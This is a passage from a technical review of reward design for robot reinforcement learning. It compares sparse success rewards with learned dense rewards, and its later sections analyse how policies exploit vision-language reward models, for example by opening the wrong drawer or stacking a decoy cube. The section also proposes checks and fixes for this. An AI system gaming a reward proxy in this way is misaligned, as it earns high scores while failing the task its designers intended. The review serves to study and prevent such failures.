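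The simulation experiments used the same algorithm to train policies on eight tasks, with three runs each. FLORA's policies reached 96% success on the four easier tasks after 100,000 steps and 42% on the four harder ones after 200,000. The best of the alternatives, which included a sparse reward, reached just over half FLORA's success rate on the harder tasks.

### Starting from a policy that sometimes succeeds

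Yang, Wang and colleagues tested RARM on a real two-armed robot that already had some limited ability. They started with π0, the pre-trained general policy also used as the starting point in SARM's T-shirt experiments. π0 produces a movement by refining a set of random numbers. The DSRL method leaves π0 unchanged and trains a small second policy to choose those starting numbers, so the robot explores only movements that π0 can produce.

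They trained this second policy with a sparse success reward, the general reward model Robometer, or RARM. The table shows successes out of 30 before training and after 30, 60 and 90 rollouts.

| Task | Before training | Sparse reward | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | 10 | 16, 19, 23 | 17, 18, 20 | 19, 23, 29 |
| Taking an eraser out of a box | 5 | 9, 15, 20 | 13, 17, 20 | 17, 21, 25 |
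| Passing a container between arms | 2 | 5, 12, 14 | 3, 4, 5 | 14, 22, 23 |
| Folding a shirt | 2 | 2, 3, 7 | 4, 9, 9 | 4, 12, 25 |

RARM led in every comparison except the shirt after 30 rollouts, where it tied with Robometer at 4. Some of its leads, such as 19 to 16 on the drawer, are small enough to be chance. Its lead of 25 to 7 on the shirt is too large to be plausibly explained by chance in the test trials, although another training run might have given a different gap.

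The sparse reward also worked here. After 90 rollouts, which is only 15 minutes of robot movement, successes on the eraser task rose from 5 to 20. π0 succeeded in a sixth of its attempts at that task before any training, so the robot soon received rewards.

Yang, Wang and colleagues say the sparse reward did poorly on the shirt task because the robot rarely completed a fold during exploration. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation. π0 folded the shirt in 2 of 30 attempts, and at that rate 90 rollouts would include about six successes. It succeeded equally rarely on the container task, yet the sparse reward raised the number of successes to 14 on that task and only 7 on the shirt.

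The difference in task length may explain this. The second policy makes 12 choices per attempt at passing the container and 40 per attempt at folding the shirt. Even when it arrives, a single reward at the end of 40 choices gives little indication of which ones mattered. Dense rewards can help with this problem, known as credit assignment, as well as with finding the first success. The two tasks differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

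RARM's reference recordings also came from successful attempts by π0. This meant nobody had to record one, but the robot had to succeed at least once before RARM could score anything. At 2 successes in 30, the first success takes about 15 attempts on average. As tested, the method can therefore speed up learning on a task the robot occasionally completes, but for a task it never completes, someone would have to supply the recording.

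RARM's nine simulated tasks don't settle whether dense rewards beat sparse ones, because no method there used the success signal alone.

### Starting from nothing in simulation

The largest gap between dense and sparse rewards appears on STDR's three cube tasks in the ManiSkill simulator. Yang, Chen and colleagues tested the best saved version of each policy over 50 attempts.

| Reward | Pulling a cube | Pushing a cube | Picking up a cube |
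|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| VIP | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LIV | 5% | 3% | 0% |
| STDR | 96% | 94% | 63% |
| Handwritten, with exact positions | 96% | 93% | 96% |

VIP and LIV are dense rewards from models trained on large video collections. They reward the robot for making the camera image resemble the goal, but here they were hardly better than the sparse reward. STDR matched the handwritten reward on pulling and pushing but did much worse on picking up the cube. This may be because picking up the cube needs a secure grasp, which is harder to judge from an image than from the simulator's exact positions, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

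The comparison with the sparse reward also mixes two differences: how dense the reward is and whether the method had demonstrations. STDR had learned from 30 demonstrations, while the sparse policy had received none. The training algorithm, PPO, learns only from the policy's latest attempts, so it doesn't draw on stored recordings. A fairer test would give the same 30 demonstrations to a sparse learner that can use them, such as RLPD. Xu and colleagues came closer to such a test, because their sparse learner could train on demonstrations.

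Testing the best saved version may also make the learned policies look more reliable than they were. A policy that reached 63% and then got worse would still count as 63%. A designer with a real robot could also pick the best version, but testing the candidates would take robot time.

### Routes that no demonstration shows

A dense reward helps exploration only if it is higher on the way to success than elsewhere. The results of FLORA, RARM and STDR show that their rewards mostly meet this condition for routes near the demonstrations. Robometer's reward did not meet it when the robot had to pass a container from one arm to the other. After 90 rollouts, its policy succeeded in 5 of 30 attempts, compared with 14 for the sparse reward, and it had also done worse at every earlier evaluation.

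Yang, Wang and colleagues conclude that a dense reward can hinder learning when its progress estimates are unreliable. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to Robometer, because Xu and colleagues point out that general reward models of this kind rely on fine-tuning for each task, and none is reported for the RARM experiments. Still, Nie and colleagues found a similar effect in simulation, where shaping with Robometer's estimates slowed learning on one set of tasks, though it sped up learning on another.

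Routes further from the demonstrations are harder to score. Suppose the robot discovers it can find the hole by tilting the peg, catching one edge of its tip in the opening and then straightening it. This might be more reliable than the straight descent in all five recordings. A working success classifier rewards both methods equally. A progress model has never been trained on a tilted peg, so it might give it any score, and RARM's confidence gate would probably give no reward until the motion resembled the recordings again.

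Xu and colleagues describe a related problem in assembling a table. A person could attach the four legs in any order, but if every demonstration uses the same order, the learned potential discourages the others. RARM represents a whole task with only one recording, and Yang, Wang and colleagues list how to cover distinct solutions as an open question. Their policies recovered well when somebody moved the arm partway through, but that only tests whether the policies can return to the known route.

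The reward in HIL-SERL doesn't depend on the route the robot takes, so the robot can find its own. Luo and colleagues trained one policy to pick up a USB connector and insert it, and the policy learned to let go after a poor grasp and pick the connector up again before trying to insert it. A reward based on progress along clean demonstrations would probably treat letting go as a step backwards, like withdrawing a wedged peg. Discounting also gives the robot a reason to find a quicker route than the person did. On average, HIL-SERL's policies finished a task in 5.4 seconds, compared with 9.6 seconds for policies trained to imitate human demonstrations and corrections.

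### Keeping the same goal

FLORA's shaping doesn't change which policy is best under the sparse classifier, provided the designer handles the end of each attempt correctly. RARM and STDR don't guarantee this. If a policy could earn progress reward by moving the wrong object, following the reward might not lead it to complete the original task (see the next section).

The comparisons above measured actual success instead of the learned reward, so a policy that had drifted to another goal would have scored badly. FLORA's 20 out of 20 and RARM's 29 out of 30 show that the policies didn't drift on those tasks. But both experiments gave the policies limited opportunity to exploit errors in the reward. The FLORA policies practised for an hour at most. The RARM policies had 90 rollouts and could choose only among movements that π0 could produce.

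All three dense rewards also include a success signal in at least some experiments. In RARM's real-robot tests, an operator recorded the outcome of each rollout, but it is unclear from the description of the reward whether the policy received that signal.

Most of this evidence therefore concerns adding a dense reward to a sparse one, rather than replacing the sparse one. Even with a dense reward, the designer of the peg task would still have to collect hard negatives to train a classifier that distinguishes a seated peg from one on the rim.

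### Sparse rewards with human help

Luo and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that a robot can learn precise contact-rich manipulation without a dense reward. They rejected reward shaping as specific to each task, slow to design and sometimes infeasible. Their system, HIL-SERL, uses a sparse reward, 20 to 30 demonstrations and, on most tasks, human corrections. Where the policy controls a gripper, they add a small penalty for opening or closing it to discourage needless use.

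The table gives some of the results on real arms. The comparison policies learned by imitation. On the first five tasks, they had about as many practice attempts and human corrections as HIL-SERL. The comparison policy for the last task imitated 50 demonstrations.

| Task | Training time | Imitation | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mounting a solid-state drive | 1 hour | 79% | 100% |
| Inserting a memory module | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
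| Picking up and inserting a USB connector | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% |
| Fitting a car dashboard part with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 hours | 8% | 100% |

Each figure comes from 100 trials. HIL-SERL also reached 100% on the other six individual tasks, after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. The imitation policies averaged 49.7%, so human help alone doesn't explain the result. The sparse reward allowed the robot to improve on what the person showed it.

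Demonstrations help because the learner can use them to estimate returns before the robot has ever succeeded. For every recorded step, the learner moves its estimate of the return towards the reward at that step plus γ times its estimate for the next step. With γ = 0.99, the last step of a successful fifty-step peg demonstration gets an estimate of 1, the one before gets 0.99, and so on back to the first, which gets about 0.61. The estimates can therefore guide the robot at every step along the demonstrated path, even though the reward itself is sparse.

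Demonstrations provide no such guide away from the demonstrated path. If the peg lands on the rim 2 mm off centre, the recordings contain no steps from there to success, and the network has to extrapolate. When a person takes over and slides the peg into the hole, the correction supplies the missing steps at a place where the policy gets stuck.

A human operator can also make success much more frequent by taking over from the robot. In the three-stage example, suppose the operator takes over in one attempt out of five and completes the insertion. At least 20% of attempts then receive the sparse reward, which is 200 times the rate expected by chance and twice the rate at which the untrained robot completes the first stage. But Luo and colleagues warn against repeatedly taking over for long stretches that end in success. This leads the learner to overestimate returns, especially early on, and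 can make training unstable. They found that the policy improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore.

They tested how much the two kinds of help mattered on three tasks:

| Human help | Memory module | Dashboard | Flipping an object in a pan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| HIL-SERL's usual procedure | 100% | 100% | 100% |

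Demonstrations were enough for flipping, but on the memory module and dashboard tasks, even ten times as many demonstrations could not achieve what corrections did. The Jenga policy also had no corrections, only 30 demonstrations, because a person can't usefully intervene while the whip is cracking. Flipping and the Jenga task each consist of a short, fast movement, while the other two tasks require continual adjustment during contact.

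The operator has less to do as training proceeds. Luo and colleagues found that corrections became shorter and that the share of time steps under human control eventually fell to zero. Someone still had to watch throughout training, which took six hours for the timing belt.

### A repeat of the sparse recipe in 2026

HIL-SERL depends on a skilled operator, so replications matter. Johannsmeier and Narang reran HIL-SERL as a baseline on PAKT's four insertion tasks. They also tested a version that kept the SpaceMouse but replaced the low-level controller, which turns the policy's commands into joint torques. PAKT adds guidance by hand to the new controller. All three versions use a sparse reward classifier.

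Each cell below gives the final success rate and the total human intervention during training, measured by the area under the intervention-rate curve.

| Task | HIL-SERL | HIL-SERL with new controller | PAKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peg | 100%, 6,276 | 100%, 2,690 | 100%, 980 |
| Memory module | 88%, 8,780 | 99%, 5,205 | 98%, 3,325 |
| Tray fixture | 99%, 5,937 | 98%, 2,026 | 99%, 1,342 |
| Power connector for the tray | 85%, 9,286 | 98%, 2,920 | 99%, 1,327 |

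These results support the claim that a sparse classifier is enough for precise insertion when a person helps. They also suggest that another laboratory won't necessarily match HIL-SERL's original 100%, since the rerun averaged 88% on the memory module over five training runs.

Changing only the controller, without making the reward denser, reduced human intervention during learning by 41% to 69%. So exploration can also depend on how accurately an arm carries out commands and how gently it meets a surface. One operator did all the demonstrations and corrections and knew which version was running, so the exact reductions may not apply elsewhere.

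### What else differed between the experiments

The success of sparse rewards varies enormously between these studies, and it follows the amount of help the policy received.

| Study | Policy starts from | Human corrections | Success with a sparse reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| STDR, ManiSkill | Nothing | None | 0–1% |
| FLORA, real arm | 5 or 20 demonstrations | None described | 0–40% |
| RARM, real robot | Pre-trained π0 | None described | 23–77% |
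| HIL-SERL | 20–30 demonstrations | On most tasks | 100% |

The tasks differ too, so the table alone doesn't show that help caused the difference. HIL-SERL's test with and without corrections is better evidence because it kept the tasks the same. It also shows that corrections are one of the things that make sparse rewards work, and FLORA's sparse baseline lacked them. A policy with five demonstrations and no corrections would be a weak version of HIL-SERL.

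A pre-trained policy helps only if it is already fairly competent. Luo and colleagues tried residual reinforcement learning, which trains adjustments to a cloned policy. With 200 demonstrations, it succeeded in 97% of flipping trials but 0% of trials on the memory module and the dashboard. Cloning alone had succeeded in 12% of trials on the memory module, so the adjustments made the policy worse on that task. Luo and colleagues argue that the approach struggles when the cloned policy is poor.

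HIL-SERL's results partly hide the effect of task length. The robot assembled a whole shelf in ten out of ten trials, but no single policy learned the whole job from one reward at the end. The researchers divided the job into three parts, trained a separate policy for each, and used scripted movements to get from one to the next. They did the same for the computer motherboard. By choosing where each short task began and ended, they supplied the kind of structure that a stage-aware reward provides.

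Which method works better also depends on how long training can last. STDR's policies typically needed one to two million steps to reach 100% on the simpler Meta-World tasks. At the peg robot's five commands a second, that would take between 56 and 111 hours. HIL-SERL's robots receive ten commands a second, or at most 90,000 in two and a half hours. A dense reward can make learning from scratch possible but still too slow for a real arm. But an experiment that stops after an hour favours a reward that works quickly, even if a sparse reward would have caught up later.

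FLORA, RARM and STDR each report comparisons that favour their own method, and each chose the tasks, the time limits and the strength of the sparse baseline. This doesn't make the results wrong, but none of these studies gave the same demonstrations and the same operator to two robots, one with a sparse reward and one with a learned dense reward. It is therefore unclear how much a dense reward adds once a person is already correcting the policy, or how many hours of correction it could replace. Running that experiment would be more informative than another comparison of the same kind.

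### Choosing a reward for a particular task

Before building anything more complicated, a designer can clone a policy from the demonstrations and run it 30 times to check whether the sparse reward is too rare. If the policy succeeds five times, as π0 did with the eraser, a sparse reward will give the robot something to learn from within minutes. If it never succeeds, the true success rate could still be almost 10%, but the designer should expect slow progress without other help.

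A sparse reward is better when the task is short, someone can watch the training, and a classifier can reliably recognise success. It also suits tasks where the robot may need to back out, grasp again or find a method the demonstrator didn't use. The peg meets these conditions if a person is available for an hour or two. Five demonstrations would be few to start with, but recording more is quick. The operator in the PAKT experiments recorded 20 insertions in two and a half to four minutes.

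A dense reward is more useful when complete successes are very rare, the task has many steps in a fixed order, and the camera or another sensor can detect intermediate progress. Shirt folding is a good example because partial folds are visible and one signal at the end gave the robot little guidance. A dense reward can also be reused. FLORA needs a new search for each type of task, but the same reward then worked on boxes in new positions and on two new boxes. With HIL-SERL, somebody might have to supervise another training session for each variant that the first policy couldn't handle.

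If the peg robot has to practise overnight without an operator, adding a potential to the sparse classifier is safer than using progress as the reward, because the potential can't change which policy is best. The robot may still be slow to learn to withdraw a wedged peg. The designer could also start some attempts with the peg already at the mouth of the hole, which makes success more frequent without changing the reward.

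## How a policy exploits a reward model that looks accurate

Before trusting a learned reward, designers usually check that it scores successes above failures on held-out recordings, and they watch the success rate during training. Watching the success rate would catch most of the exploits described so far. A policy that parks the peg where a classifier wrongly labels it a success, carries an empty gripper into the next stage or hovers just short of the goal doesn't complete the task, so its success rate stays low. But the same training can also make a policy both succeed more often and exploit the reward more often.

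### Why low error on recordings is not enough

As with the frozen success classifiers, training changes which situations occur, so a reward model's error on recordings may differ from its error on the trained policy's rollouts. Suppose a test set for the peg's reward has 10,000 frames, ten of which show the peg on the rim. The model scores those ten frames 1 instead of 0 and makes no other mistakes, so its mean error is 0.001. If a policy then learns to leave the peg on the rim for 90 of the 100 steps in each rollout, the model's mean error on those rollouts is 0.9.

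Fluri, Lang and colleagues show in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) that low prediction error in a reward model does not guarantee low regret, which is the true reward a policy loses compared with the best possible policy.

A low mean error limits the error in a particular situation only if enough of the test frames show that situation. If a situation makes up a share *d* of the test frames and the mean error over all frames is *E*, the mean error in that situation is at most *E*/*d*. For the rim, that limit is 0.001/0.001 = 1, which rules nothing out. If 20% of the frames showed the rim, the limit would be 0.005. The mean error has to be small compared with the share of test frames that show the rarest situation the policy might learn to seek out. Five clean insertions contain no frames of the rim, so a low error on them sets no limit on the error there.

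### RoboReward and Robometer

One response is to use a reward model trained on far more data. RoboReward and Robometer both take a video and a written instruction as input, and both are intended for new tasks without new demonstrations.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a vision-language model to score a whole attempt from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Most of their source videos showed successful attempts, so they created failures by cutting some videos short and pairing others with instructions that the robot doesn't fulfil, such as "clean the pot on the stove" when it puts a pepper in the pot. Adding real policy attempts scored by people brought the training set to 45,072 examples.

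On 2,831 test examples checked by people, the larger of the two models was off by 0.67 points on average, the lowest error of 22 models. Without the created failures, the smaller model's error rose from 0.85 to 1.45.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether a reward model's accuracy on held-out recordings predicts how well it trains a policy. They trained policies on three simulated tasks with reward models of varying accuracy and found a correlation of 0.83 between the reward model's accuracy and the policy's performance. On a real arm, training with RoboReward raised success from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey onto a towel and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. Training with rewards from a person raised success to 75% with the monkey and 90% with the drawer.

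*Robometer* takes a different approach to failures, whose progress is hard to label. Its training combines three objectives:

- **Progress.** For each frame of a successful recording, the model predicts *t*/*T*, as ReWiND does.
- **Success.** For each frame, it predicts whether the task is complete.
- **Preference.** Given two videos and one instruction, it predicts which video does the task better.

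The preference objective requires only a label for which of two videos is better, so it can use failed attempts that nobody has given a progress value. Some pairs consist of a success and a failure at the same task, and others consist of a normal video and a rewound one. A third kind shows two different tasks, and the video that doesn't match the instruction gets a progress target of 0.

The table shows how the preference objective and the failed attempts affect results on recordings from new scenes. The first two measures are correlations, and the third is the difference between the average final rewards of successes and failures.

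| Training | Rises with time in successes | Ranks attempts by quality | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Preferences added | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Preferences and failed attempts added | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

As with ReWiND and SARM, a test on successful recordings alone would barely have distinguished the three versions.

### Forty-five false positives

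The Robometer paper compared the two models by training a real robot on a cluttered table. The starting policy was π0, steered with DSRL as in the RARM experiments. After 10,000 steps, success had risen from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with the smaller RoboReward model.

RoboReward had 6 true positives and 45 false positives when detecting success during training, while Robometer had 18 true positives and no false positives. RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot handled something other than the bowl it was supposed to move.

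About 88% of RoboReward's reported successes were therefore false, yet the policy's success rate more than doubled. A designer who watched only that rate might have concluded that the reward was working. The count comes from the designers of a competing model and covers one task, so it is weak evidence of how often RoboReward makes this mistake elsewhere, and it doesn't show that Robometer avoids it.

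### Opening the wrong drawer

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested Robometer for the same weakness in *CRITICHACK*. (Jiaxuan Luo and Xingguo Xu are not the Luo and Xu who developed HIL-SERL.) A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm, starting with the upper drawer partly open. They counted a wrong-drawer failure when the robot failed at the task and pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out.

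The initial policy was a diffusion policy trained only on demonstrations. Like π0, it refines random numbers into movements. It opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts and had a wrong-drawer failure in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues trained copies of it by reinforcement learning, using 5,040 attempts per training run, and tested each copy on the same 512 starting conditions. The simulator measured the outcomes, so the reward model did not affect the counts.

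The table gives changes in percentage points with 95% margins of error. Where the upper and lower margins differ, it gives the larger one. "True completion" rewards the policy for how far the middle drawer really opened.

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 ± 3.4 | +10.9 ± 3.6 |
| RoboReward, larger model | +5.9 ± 4.7 | +11.6 ± 3.8 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 ± 3.2 | +11.1 ± 3.4 |
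| True completion | +13.9 ± 4.4 | +1.6 ± 3.6 |

All five training runs with Robometer as the reward increased both success and wrong-drawer failures. With true completion as the reward, success rose at least as much, but the change in wrong-drawer failures was within the margin of error. The task, starting policy and training algorithm were the same, so the difference must come from the reward. Three more runs with each of these two rewards gave similar results.

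The rise in success also looks better than it was, because some successful attempts opened the upper drawer as well. Over all eight Robometer runs, such attempts made up 5.1 of the 10.0 points by which success rose. With true completion, they made up 3.7 of 14.5 points.

The published recipe in the third row subtracts 1 per step, adds the progress estimate and ends the attempt once Robometer's success probability exceeds 0.6. On a separate set of drawer attempts, the probability exceeded that threshold in 73% of successes and 89% of wrong-drawer failures. Robometer had no false positives with the bowl, so a false-positive count applies only to the task and policy for which it was measured.

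Luo and colleagues then ran policies from the simulator on a real arm without further training, with 120 trials for each reward. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% for the initial policy to 24.2% after training with Robometer and to 10.0% after training with true completion. The 14.2-point gap between the two rewards has a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer, but this 6.7-point increase has a margin of 9.2 points and could be due to chance. The evidence is therefore stronger for the rise in wrong-drawer failures than for the rise in success.

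### Why the accuracy check passes

A common measure of a reward model's accuracy is AUROC, the chance that a random success scores higher than a random failure (reported as AUC for Dream2Reward). Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 on all of the initial policy's attempts, but 0.539 when the only failures included were wrong-drawer failures.

Both figures can hold because the overall AUROC is a weighted average. Let S stand for successes, W for wrong-drawer failures, N for all other failures and F for W and N together. Then

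*A*(S, F) = λ *A*(S, W) + (1 − λ) *A*(S, N)

where *A* is the AUROC between two groups and λ is the share of failures that belong to W. The initial policy had 72 wrong-drawer failures and 352 others, so λ is 72/424, or about 0.17. In most of the others the robot made little progress, and Robometer separated these from successes with an AUROC of 0.914. The average is 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850.

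The wrong-drawer failures have little weight in the overall AUROC. Even if Robometer had scored every one of them above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been about 0.76. Something close to this happened in a second study, which started from a policy already trained on learned rewards. There, the overall AUROC was 0.813, but the AUROC between successes and wrong-drawer failures was 0.372, which is worse than guessing.

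To test whether Robometer uses the name of the drawer, Luo and colleagues scored the same videos with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", all scores fell to nearly zero, so the model distinguishes between kinds of task. With "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer should have lost their reward, but their average score rose from 0.68 to 0.75 and stayed above that of attempts that had opened the top one. RoboReward made the same mistake.

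This happened even though Robometer's training includes videos paired with the wrong instruction. One plausible reason is that two tasks picked from a large collection usually differ in the action or the kind of object, so the model is rarely trained to identify which of several identical drawers an instruction refers to. Luo and colleagues recommend training on hard negatives that show the same action on another object in the scene.

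These results are consistent with the correlation of 0.83 that Lee and colleagues found between accuracy and success, because success rose in the drawer experiments too. But a reward model's accuracy can predict that the policy will succeed more often without indicating which failures will also become more common.

### Why success rises as well

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the initial policy. The policy then maximizes

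expected reward − β × KL

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's distribution of rollouts is from the old one's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution has a known form. If π₀(τ) is the initial probability of a rollout τ and *r*(τ) is its reward, the new probability is

π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) e^(*r*(τ)/β)

Each rollout's probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. A smaller β gives high-reward rollouts more weight.

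The drawer averages roughly illustrate this. Initially, about 17% of attempts were successes, 14% were wrong-drawer failures and 69% were other failures. Robometer's mean scores were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 over all attempts, which implies a mean of about 0.18 for the other failures. The calculation below sets β to 0.5 and treats the reward as constant within each class, although it varied in the experiment.

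| Outcome | Initial share | Mean reward | e^(*r*/0.5) | Share × factor | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 0.611 | 29% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 0.474 | 23% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 0.989 | 48% |

The products add up to about 2.07, and dividing each by that total gives the new shares. Success rises to just under 30% and wrong-drawer failures to about 23%, while the other failures make up a smaller share than before.

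Wrong-drawer failures can become more common even though success has the highest mean reward in this example. When β is large, training changes the policy only slightly, and an outcome becomes more common if its mean reward is above the average of all rollouts. If the mean reward for wrong-drawer failures were only 0.45, far below that for success, their share would still rise to about 18%.

Luo and colleagues did the calculation properly, reweighting all 512 individual attempts until the mean reward had risen as much as it did in training. This predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 7.2. In the eight Robometer runs, they rose by an average of 10.0 and 10.2 points. The formula underestimates the rise in wrong-drawer failures, perhaps partly because it can only redistribute probability among behaviours the initial policy already showed, while real training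 also creates new ones.

Individual attempts show the same exchange. In the study with the previously trained policy, Luo and colleagues compared attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training. Over five runs, 302 failures of other kinds became successes, and another 189 became wrong-drawer failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-drawer failures, and 50 wrong-drawer failures became successes.

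Stronger optimization can produce the more familiar kind of reward hacking, in which success falls. Luo and colleagues also trained a much simpler policy that chose among 24 fixed sequences of starting noise. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 while wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54. The policy had settled on the highest-scoring sequences, which mostly opened the wrong drawer. Monitoring the success rate would have revealed reward hacking in this policy, but not in the ones whose success rate rose.

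### Predicting the failure on another task

Luo and colleagues had fitted their explanation to known results, so for a more convincing test, they made predictions about a second simulated task. The robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block and leave a second cube, the decoy, alone. Before training, they predicted for each of three arrangements whether Robometer would make the robot stack the decoy more often.

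Here the reward for stacking the decoy should be compared with the reward for stacking the red cube, not with the average over all rollouts. The initial policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so a policy that learns to reach for one position more often makes fewer stacks with the cube from the other. Stacking the decoy should therefore become more common only if it receives a higher reward than stacking the red cube. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second position, whichever cube it was. When the decoy was nearly the same red, position affected the score more than which cube the robot had stacked.

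| Arrangement | Mean score, decoy stacked | Mean score, red cube stacked | Prediction for decoy stacks | Decoy stacks before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube first, near-red decoy second | 0.67 | 0.55 | Rise | 20% → 69% |
| Near-red decoy first, red cube second | 0.52 | 0.73 | No rise | 18% → 0% |
| Red cube first, near-red or blue decoy second | 0.45 | 0.67 | No rise | 18% → 0% |

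All three predictions held, over three training runs each. In the first arrangement, training on the true outcome eliminated decoy stacks, so the policy could learn the right behaviour. In the other two arrangements, Robometer's policies stacked the red cube in 88% and 84% of attempts. Swapping the two cubes in the first arrangement was enough to turn a harmful reward into a good one.

But the predictions depended on choosing the right comparison. In the second arrangement, decoy stacks scored 0.52 and the average over all attempts was 0.34, so the rule used for the drawers would have wrongly predicted a rise. Before applying the rule, a designer has to know how the initial policy chooses between outcomes, which may not be obvious on an unfamiliar task.

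### A check before training

Luo and colleagues turn the rule into a check that needs no training:

1. Run the initial policy on the planned test conditions.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures have a higher mean score than the attempts they compete with.

Their checks used 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. Software can label the outcomes in simulation, but a person has to label the videos of a real robot.

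The check was right in all nine studies in which they trained the full policy, and they made seven of those predictions before training. The nine studies aren't independent, since they cover only two tasks and mostly use Robometer. On videos of the initial policy on the real arm, Robometer's average score was 0.59 for wrong-drawer failures, 0.34 for successes, and 0.10 over all trials, so the check would have rejected Robometer there too.

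The check also worked better than AUROC. Across the runs of the simpler drawer policy with Robometer, the amount by which wrong-drawer failures outscored the average correlated at 0.80 with the increase in those failures, while the AUROC between successes and wrong-drawer failures correlated at only 0.10.

The check covers only failures that the designer thought to label and that the initial policy already produces. If a failure never occurs in 512 attempts, the check provides no score for it, even though its true rate could be as high as about 0.6% (at 95% confidence).

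### Putting the other objects back

If the check rejects a reward, gentler training only slows the problem. Luo and colleagues found that wrong-drawer failures increased at every stage as the policy moved away from its starting point. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer" didn't help either, because the difference was higher for wrong-drawer failures than for successes.

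To fix this, they use the simulator to remove the evidence that misleads the model. After an attempt, they restore the saved state for each of the eight frames to be scored. They put every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its original position, then render the frames again for Robometer to score. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, it now looks as if it had pulled at nothing.

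With this re-rendered reward, wrong-drawer failures scored an average of 0.19 before training, below the overall average of 0.27, while successes still averaged 0.61. In the rough illustration above, these scores would raise success to about 32% and lower wrong-drawer failures to about 11%. In actual training, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures changed by 1.9 ± 3.7, almost the same changes as with true completion. In the stacking arrangement that Robometer had exploited, success rose from 19% to 82% and decoy stacks disappeared. On the real arm, the policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for Robometer's policies, and success rates were about the same. These trials took place after the others and weren't interleaved with the Robometer trials.

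Two controls show that the benefit came from resetting the objects. When Luo and colleagues rendered the frames again without resetting anything, the failures grew as before. They also tried giving no reward whenever an unnamed object moved more than 1 mm. This cut the drawer policy's successes from 88 to 25 out of 512, because the policy had also nudged another drawer in 85 of the 88 initial successes.

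Re-rendering needs no labels or new reward model, but it needs a simulator that can restore every object's position, a list of the objects each instruction names, and an extra round of rendering for every attempt. It also hides side effects, so a robot that opens the middle drawer and knocks over something else would lose no reward for the damage.

A success classifier also worked, and for this task a few hundred labelled attempts from the right kind of policy were more useful than Robometer's training on a million trajectories. Luo and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to 384 attempts with outcomes from the simulator, including attempts by policies that had trained on learned rewards. Starting from the previously trained policy, training with the classifier raised success by 15.8 points, compared with 8.4 for Robometer, without increasing wrong-drawer failures. Multiplying the classifier's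 output by Robometer's score did not clearly improve results further.

### How much of this applies to five demonstrations

*CRITICHACK* is a preprint, and its main experiments cover two simulated tasks, with real-robot trials on only one. The upper drawer was partly open, which made it easy to choose by mistake, and the initial policy already opened it fairly often. In the wider set of experiments with the simpler policy, wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of 29 settings. The exploited rewards all came from models pre-trained on large datasets, so applying the results to a reward fitted to five peg recordings is an inference.

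For any set of scores, the AUROC over all failures is the average of the AUROCs for each group of failures, weighted by group size. Suppose a test of the peg's reward model includes 90 failures with the peg in the air and 10 with the peg on the rim. If the model separates the first group perfectly from successes but can't distinguish the second group from successes, its AUROC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. A designer should report the AUROC for the rim failures separately.

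Here too, whether training reinforces an outcome should depend on how its reward compares with that of competing attempts. For example, a policy cloned from the five recordings might make 120 attempts, seating the peg in 24, leaving it on the rim in 18 and failing in some other way in 78. If a dense reward gives these groups averages of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the overall average is 0.4. Attempts that end on the rim score above that average, so training would probably make them more common along with successful ones, even though the reward correctly ranks success higher. If the reward is given at every step, the designer should compare returns, because an attempt that reaches the rim early accumulates the rim's reward for longer.

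A sparse classifier would usually do better on this check, but the result depends on the policy. Suppose the classifier rewards every seated peg, 5% of pegs on the rim and nothing else. With the cloned policy above, the overall average reward is about 0.21 and the average for pegs on the rim is 0.05, so the classifier passes. If the policy never seats the peg, the overall average falls to 0.0075 and the same classifier fails. This is another reason to start with a policy that sometimes succeeds. The check is also noisy with so few attempts, since the chance of seeing no false positives among 18 pegs on the rim is about 40%.

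Potential-based shaping with the final potential set to 0 can't favour the rim over the hole, so only the classifier needs checking.

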